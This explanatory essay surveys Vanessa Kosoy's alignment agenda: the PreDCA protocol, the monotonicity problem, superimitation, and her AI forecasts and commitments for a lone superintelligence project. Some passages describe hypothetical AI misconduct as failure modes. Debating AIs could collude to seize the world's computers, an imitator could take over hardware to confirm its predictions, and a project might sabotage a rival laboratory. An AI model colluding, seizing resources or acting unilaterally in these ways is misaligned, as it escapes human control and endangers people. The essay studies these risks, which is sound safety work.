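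A physicalist agent cares about which computations the universe runs. Kosoy and Appel's *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* (2021) introduced a "bridge transform" to identify them. It takes a joint hypothesis about physics and the results of computations, and adds information about which of those results show up in the physical world. Roughly, a computation runs if the physical world would have been different had its result been different. For example, if someone works out 7 × 9 on a calculator, the world depends on the answer. Physicalist agents all have the same type of goal, defined over computations, so one can say exactly when two of them want the same thing.

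### PreDCA

In April 2022 Kosoy combined these ideas in a protocol called PreDCA, for "precursor detection, classification and assistance." The AI goes through the hypotheses in its prior as follows:

1. It looks for its precursors, the agents that could have prevented its existence. An agent H is a precursor of the AI if there is a policy such that, had H followed it, the AI's program would never have run.
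2. It classifies the precursors. Humans are benign, agents running a deceptive simulation are malign, and animals or earlier AIs are irrelevant.
3. It discards every hypothesis that contains a malign precursor.
4. In the remaining hypotheses, it infers the utility functions of the human precursors, combines them, and acts on the result.

Precursors include an engineer who could have cancelled the project and also that engineer's great-grandmother. Kosoy later suggested picking out the user from among the precursors by causal closeness, since the user sees almost everything the AI displays and can quickly affect what it observes. The AI gains nothing by making people easier to please, because only people as they were before the change count as precursors.

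To infer a goal, the AI favours utility functions that are simple and by which the person does better than most alternative policies would. The score of U is the number of bits by which the person beats chance, minus the length of U:

−log₂ Pr[a randomly drawn policy does at least as well by U] − K(U)

One reader worried that this might fit a person too closely. If all sequences of actions are equally likely and a life contains more bits of action than it takes to describe a brain, the best-scoring goal could be "act exactly as this brain would." If the life contains 10 trillion bits of action and the brain takes a trillion bits to describe, that goal would score 9 trillion. The problem seems to come from drawing policies uniformly. If simpler policies are more likely, the probability of drawing a trillion-bit brain is around one in 2 to the trillionth power, and the contrived goal's score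 falls to about zero.

Kosoy listed several weaknesses in her own proposal. The definition of a precursor may have holes. If the engineer is certain to build the AI under a hypothesis, asking what would happen if the engineer did not is contradictory, so she proposed also checking looser versions of the hypothesis that leave the choice open. She had no concrete plan for the classifier, which needs knowledge from outside computer science. Once the AI was confident that it had identified its users, it would defer to them only as far as the inferred utility function required.

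Martín Soto, who had written a summary of PreDCA, objected that a dangerous optimiser with its own aims could also arise outside the hypotheses, in the shortcuts the AI uses to update its beliefs. A realistic AI would need complicated shortcuts because it cannot check every hypothesis. Kosoy replied that the AI would use an algorithm proved, or at least conjectured, to converge to the correct hypothesis. Soto said this resolved his misunderstanding. Someone would still have to find such an algorithm, and a conjecture that it converges would offer little protection.

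She also hoped that an agreement theorem would make the filter unnecessary. If the AI and the user share a universe, each see what the other sees and start from similar priors, they might have to reach compatible beliefs. A simulation good enough to fool the AI forever would have to contain the user, who should then find it equally plausible. But the theorem is unproved, and Kosoy noted that it may also require the two to have similar utility functions, which would make the argument circular.

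Soto's *A short critique of Vanessa Kosoy's PreDCA* (2022) raised a broader worry about the filter. The AI has to search an enormous space of hypotheses for a true one, and designers would again depend on imperfect ways of weeding out the dangerous ones. Kosoy considered using what she called an "atheist prior" to exclude simulation hypotheses from the start. She thought building one might be very difficult in practice. It might require studying which other universes contain intelligent life and what that life wants.

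### The monotonicity problem

Soto also pointed out that a PreDCA agent could only want more computations to run. This "monotonicity principle" followed from the original bridge transform. Whatever the evidence, each hypothesis left open the possibility that extra computations were running, up to all of them, and under maximin the agent assumes the worst case. People want to prevent simulations of someone suffering, but an agent with that goal would have to assume that such a simulation was running whatever it did, so it would have no reason to act.

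In 2022 Kosoy argued that monotonicity also made other safety methods dangerous for physicalist agents. Debate, in which two AIs argue opposite sides before a human judge, relies on one side's gain being the other's loss. If both can only want more computations, their interests cannot be exactly opposed. They would do better to take over the world together and run each debater's program on the input "you won." An AI rewarded for accurate imitation could likewise seize enough computers to run itself on inputs that show its predictions coming true. She concluded that if malign hypotheses are a serious threat, methods that do not learn the user's values might be doomed.

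In 2024 she found a way to drop the principle. The new framework replaces the old condition on hypotheses with a weaker one. Roughly, if one program's output determines whether another runs, the first must run too, and logically equivalent programs either all run or none do. Ogren's post works this out with a "conservative" bridge transform, which starts from the possibilities with the fewest extra computations instead of letting Murphy add any number of them. An agent can now want a computation not to run. Two debaters can also have opposed goals again, although each might still prefer seizing the computers to winning the argument.

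The change answers only part of Soto's critique. He had also argued that the bridge transform finds the computations whose results the universe has information about, which are not necessarily the ones that run. Suppose one program searches for a proof that a set of axioms is contradictory, and another for a proof that it is not. Running one can give the universe information about the other's result, even if the other never runs. Ogren accepts something similar when he counts 63 objects in a 7 by 9 grid as an instance of multiplying 7 by 9. This is harmless for arithmetic but matters more if the computation is a person.

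### Physicalist superimitation

In the 2023 agenda, PreDCA became "physicalist superimitation", and the intelligence measure developed into the "algorithmic descriptive agency measure". Unlike an imitator, which does what the user would do, a superimitator pursues the user's values with more intelligence than the user has. Kosoy still lists physicalist superimitation as a candidate alignment protocol in *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, a funding proposal for her group CORAL. She has said on the Shortform that something like it could make a full superintelligence easier to align than an AI confined to narrow tasks, the opposite of a common view at MIRI.

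About a year after publishing the physicalism article, Kosoy reported that she had worked mostly on bandits and made little progress on the article's open problems, but had found no new flaws. Soto had doubts about PreDCA but called it probably the most serious attempt to make something like coherent extrapolated volition workable. Coherent extrapolated volition is the older idea of an AI that does what humanity would want if it knew more and thought more clearly. Ogren argues that physicalism was built to solve one problem and turned out to help with several others, which suggests that it captures something deep. This argument has some weight, but many of those problems come from giving the agent a privileged viewpoint, so it is less surprising that removing that viewpoint helps with them together.

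A critic of a more recent proposal, computational superimitation, complained that very few people understand its assumptions well enough to question them. The critic hoped that Kosoy and Appel would not decide on their own that the proposal was ready. Kosoy replied that the theory first had to be developed much further and that her group would test it on small models. She would support a global moratorium that also applied to CORAL, but without one she would not wait for an academic consensus she expected never to come.

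## How did she expect AI to develop, and what should a careful developer do?

Kosoy's protocols depend on theorems that nobody has proved yet, so it matters how much time remains before AI becomes dangerous and what it will look like then. Her entries on these questions are less technical than the rest of the page and easier to compare with events.

### Failures that become rarer but do not stop

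In August 2020 Kosoy considered a Solomonoff inductor, an idealised predictor that starts from the Solomonoff prior and so favours short programs. Given a long run of zeros, it soon assigns a probability close to 1 to the next digit being another zero. But at each position n it also gives some weight to the hypothesis "zeros until n, then a one", whose program is about as long as the shortest description of n. Most large numbers have no short description, so this weight is usually negligible. At a position that is easy to describe, such as one billion, the weight is larger, and the predictor assigns a lower probability to another zero.

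Suppose one billion takes 12 bits to describe and a typical number of that size takes 30. Each extra bit halves the weight, so the predictor's uncertainty at the billionth position is 2¹⁸, or about 260,000, times its uncertainty at an ordinary position nearby. Much later positions can also have short descriptions, because the largest number that a program of a given length can print, called the Busy Beaver function, grows faster with length than any computable function. Kosoy concluded that the occasional spikes in uncertainty shrink about as slowly as the inverse of that function grows. She expected learners with limited computing power to converge faster, but still very slowly.

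This is compatible with good average performance. If a 100-bit program generates the sequence, a standard convergence theorem limits the predictor's total squared error to about 35, even over an infinite sequence, so fewer than 140 predictions can be off by 0.5 or more. But the theorem doesn't limit how late those errors can occur.

Kosoy thought any learner that favours simplicity would fail in this way at "faultlines", where a simple new distinction begins to matter. For example, a trading program might do well for years until it manages so much money that its own trades move prices. Developers working by trial and error would see longer and longer stretches without a failure and think the system was becoming robust. She feared that AI could go from below human ability to far above it during one such stretch, and that the next failure would be impossible to recover from.

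She therefore argued that an AI that learns from people must always be able to go back and ask them. Developers could in principle disconnect the people once the AI had a complete and accurate model of them, but a model with one remaining error looks just like a perfect one until the error matters. The AI may also never have enough computing power to hold a perfect model. The Hippocratic protocol that Kosoy proposed the following year meets this requirement, since the user keeps reporting and the AI can hand back control.

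A reader called Ofer argued that an agent inside the world it predicts might never converge, however much computing power it had. If the agent can observe its last prediction, it must allow for the rule "if the agent was more than 1 − 2^(−10¹⁰) sure of a zero last time, the next digit is a one." This rule takes far fewer than 10¹⁰ bits to write, so it has enough weight to stop the agent from being that sure twice in a row. A zero where the rule predicts a one would refute it, so the argument works only if there are many similar rules to replace it. The doubt is also far too small to affect what an AI does. Kosoy's own argument is more worrying in practice, because the doubts at simple positions can be large.

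Another reader asked whether people could make the laws of physics more likely to fail by building something simple and unprecedented, such as a huge, perfect grid of hydrogen atoms. Kosoy replied that experimental physicists do this all the time, since they look for new physics in circumstances that are novel but easy to describe.

In February 2023 Kosoy linked to a case in which a human beat a top Go program by learning an adversarial policy, a way of playing designed to exploit a program's weaknesses. The case shows that a system can be superhuman on average and still have a serious flaw. It is weaker evidence for her argument about faultlines, because someone had deliberately searched for the flaw.

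### The imitation plateau

In September 2020, when the language model GPT-3 was new, Kosoy described a scenario in which AI reaches roughly human level and then stalls. Her argument concerned algorithms that work only in the realizable setting, where one of the learner's hypotheses describes exactly what it is learning about. With enough computing power, a hypothesis could describe a human mind exactly, but none could describe the whole world exactly. Such an algorithm might therefore fail to learn about the world directly, yet succeed in imitating a person who can.

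Such an AI would be hard to push far beyond human ability. Developers could run it faster, remove some noise from its behaviour, or have it simulate a person on a good day. Automation would spread through the economy while AI improved little. Eventually someone, perhaps helped by these AIs, would find the missing ingredients of general intelligence, and superhuman AI might then arrive quickly.

Vladimir Nesov, a LessWrong reader, thought the stall would be brief. He proposed having the imitators write out their reasoning in full and training the next generation on the result. Ordinary text leaves out most of the slow, deliberate thinking behind it, so better data might be all that was missing. Kosoy doubted that this would lead to superintelligence. A learner that copies a stream of thought has no way to separate the parts that advance the goal from arbitrary choices of phrasing, so copying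 may be harder than achieving the goal itself.

Nesov replied that the imitators only had to speed up research. Kosoy agreed that the plateau "can be rather short". She added that training usually takes much more computing power than running the trained system, so the first human-level imitators would probably think much faster than people. But she suggested that data could be a bottleneck, because there is far less data on competent AI researchers than on people in general, and imitating a long stretch of coherent thought may take more data than imitating a short one.

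Developers have since found a way round her objection about streams of thought. Willison (2025), a software developer who blogs about AI, quoted the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy on reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, which became a major new stage of training in 2025. A model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, such as maths and coding puzzles, and training reinforces whatever led to correct answers. This lets the model develop its own strategies, and the reward helps separate the useful parts of its reasoning from the rest. Epoch AI's *The promise of reasoning models* gave this as a reason to expect superhuman performance from reinforcement learning rather than from training on human data.

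For a while, AI progress outside maths and code did reach something like a plateau. According to 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?*, the new models reasoned much better but still could not reliably book a flight, and one senior employee of an AI company came to expect general AI later than before. By January 2026, many people thought this was changing as coding agents improved.

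Nesov's argument depended on whether such systems would speed up research. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* found the evidence for acceleration less decisive than it first looks, and listed the gap between clean and messy tasks among the biggest unresolved questions in forecasting. Experiments to measure the gap include a real café and a shop where AI managers have to deal with staff, suppliers and government paperwork.

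None of this refutes what Kosoy wrote in 2020. She said only that the plateau "seems possible", gave no probability or date, and was describing systems that mainly imitate. She made an actual forecast later, telling Petillo that AI capable of threatening humanity's existence was probably still "multiple decades" away, and that expecting general AI within ten years was a little extreme. Her forecast now looks much too slow, given how quickly AI has since advanced in mathematics and coding.

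The error matters for her research plan. She once wrote that a good theory of deep learning was more likely than not within a decade. If danger was several decades away, the theory would probably come first. She told Petillo that regulation could only provide more time, and that developing the theory was the best use of it. If dangerous AI could arrive sooner, her argument is still a reason to delay it, but the theory would also have to advance much faster than it has so far.

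### Could AI speed up the theory?

In July 2024 Kosoy suggested a way to make it do so. AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that writes proofs a computer can check, had just solved problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. She wrote that good enough proof assistants could "supercharge" agent foundations, the mathematical study of what agents are, and might make the difference between success and failure. They would help more as AI became more capable, until proofs were no longer the bottleneck.

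Leon Lang, a researcher, objected that the methods behind proof assistants would spread to general models and make them better at reasoning, which could bring dangerous AI sooner. He pointed out that DeepMind had also tested a system, built on its general model Gemini, that worked on the Olympiad problems in ordinary language. Kosoy replied that mathematics is unusual because computers can check proofs, which makes training data easy to produce. Lang thought that models might learn to grade reasoning steps in other fields too, though less precisely.

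Kosoy also said she was not endorsing DeepMind's work. She had in mind a safety-conscious project that kept its techniques secret and perhaps offered its assistant only to selected people. Lang agreed this was possible but said the project might need so much computing power that only a large company could run it, in which case the ideas would probably spread.

Lang was largely right about the methods. Training on maths and code became a standard way to improve general models, and general models came to be used as provers. *Numina-Lean-Agent* (2026) describes a prover built from Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent, and a set of tools for Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. Users can swap in a better underlying model without further training. Companies also have a commercial motive to pursue mathematics. Jeremy Avigad, who directs an institute for computer-aided reasoning,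 said in Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) that they see its precision as part of the key to general intelligence. Kosoy's reply to Lang identified a real difference between fields, as the uneven progress of 2025 showed, but the techniques still spread beyond mathematics.

She was right that AI assistants would become powerful. In August 2026, Willison (2026) reported that an internal OpenAI model had solved ten problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science whose main questions had gone at least a decade without progress. OpenAI put the cost at less than $2,000 per problem but did not say how much it had spent on problems the model failed to solve.

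Researchers have begun to use such tools close to Kosoy's field. *From Agents to Axioms* reports that AI agents built a Lean library for statistical learning theory, which underlies her agenda, in just under 62 hours in May 2026. The library has 412 theorems and lemmas, and the agents' changes had to pass automatic checks before being added. In *Lean-Verified Handshake*, Ondras used Lean to formalise a commitment device that lets AI agents cooperate without reading one another's code. The first project adds no new theorem in learning theory, and neither addresses Kosoy's open problems, but such a library could make new regret bounds easier to check.

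Kosoy had also warned that much of the work in agent foundations is finding the right definitions. According to *Agent foundations*, an essay by a researcher in the field, the methods are almost entirely mathematical but the aim is to understand something in the real world. A proof checker would have accepted the monotonicity principle, for example, but someone still had to notice that it did not fit what people want. A fast prover would have helped by showing sooner what the definition implied. When a reader suggested automating more of the work, Kosoy could imagine AI doing literature reviews but doubted it could come up with research ideas.

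### Commitments for a project acting alone

In April 2024 Kosoy asked what a project should promise if it could build an aligned superintelligence before anyone else. Researchers at MIRI had discussed "pivotal acts", single actions that would decisively improve humanity's prospects. The notorious example was melting all the world's GPUs, the chips used to train AI. Andrew Critch argued in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* that being an institution willing to do such a thing might have side effects that outweigh the benefits or prevent the act. He preferred a process that involved more people. Kosoy agreed that the pivotal-act strategy looked hostile and could provoke others to strike first.

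She thought a trustworthy multinational project would be one good answer, and offered her plan for the case where nobody could create one. The project would commit to the following:

- Nobody should predictably regret having supported it or having failed to oppose it. Kosoy considered this by far the most important rule.
- On Earth, it would obey international law, and local law where the two are consistent. It could still distribute cures or lobby for reforms.
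- It would build space colonies, invite most people on Earth to move there, and compensate economies that lost workers or suffered other disruption.
- It would not intervene directly in international conflicts or upset the balance of power by supplying weapons, unless this was absolutely necessary to prevent massive violations of international law and human rights.
- It would use superhuman persuasion only to argue validly for valid conclusions, and never against the interests of the person it was persuading.

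She allowed two exceptions to the rule about obeying the law. First, the project could break a law if that was absolutely necessary to prevent a catastrophe on the scale of a nuclear war. For instance, it could sabotage a laboratory about to build an AI that would kill millions, if persuasion had failed and the authorities could not act in time. Second, it could offer prisoners a place in the colonies if they faced execution or treatment that violated international rules. She suggested that a more cautious project might drop the second exception and limit the first to catastrophes that would reach the colonies.

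Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, objected that this missed the point of a pivotal act, which is to be something useful that the least advanced AI possible could do. He said a developer who already had an aligned superintelligence would not need one. Kosoy answered that the AI MIRI had in mind would still be far superhuman in some fields, and that its designers would confine it to those fields because they expected this to make alignment easier. She expected the opposite, since her plan relied on something like physicalist superimitation. In any case, she said, a project has to tell other people honestly what its AI will do.

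A reader called faul_sname asked how anyone could know in advance that one project was able to take control of the future, and worried about people who convince themselves that disaster is near and then do something terrible to prevent it. Kosoy replied that the project only had to know that its AI was aligned, based on a detailed mathematical theory whose assumptions had been tested by experiments and against other sciences. She called the evidence for a sudden takeover by one AI "far from conclusive". Part of that evidence was the possibility that an AI could repeatedly improve itself, which Kosoy and her group CORAL hope to formalise through their work on metacognitive agents.

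Her answer addresses the risk that the AI has the wrong goals, but only partly addresses the risk that the project misjudges the situation. The project itself would decide when sabotage was absolutely necessary. Rival laboratories would have to trust that decision, and few people could check the theory behind it.

faul_sname also noticed a gap in the first commitment. It would let a project punish everyone who had failed to support it, which would be dangerous for bystanders if two projects were competing and nobody knew which would win. Kosoy said she had never imagined doing this, but agreed that the plan should rule out threats explicitly. Another reader asked what it would mean to respect a person's interests when persuading a North Korean soldier, who might end up with a bad job in the West if he defected and would raise his children in a poor country if he stayed. Her list has no rule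 for such a case.

By 2026 the leading companies were close competitors, at least in mathematics. Willison described OpenAI's ten proofs as its turn to show off, a few days after Anthropic announced its own cryptography results. Kosoy had said that some of her principles would also apply in a world with several powerful projects. The ban on threats seems the most useful of these principles in such a world, because each company would have to coexist with rivals that might win.
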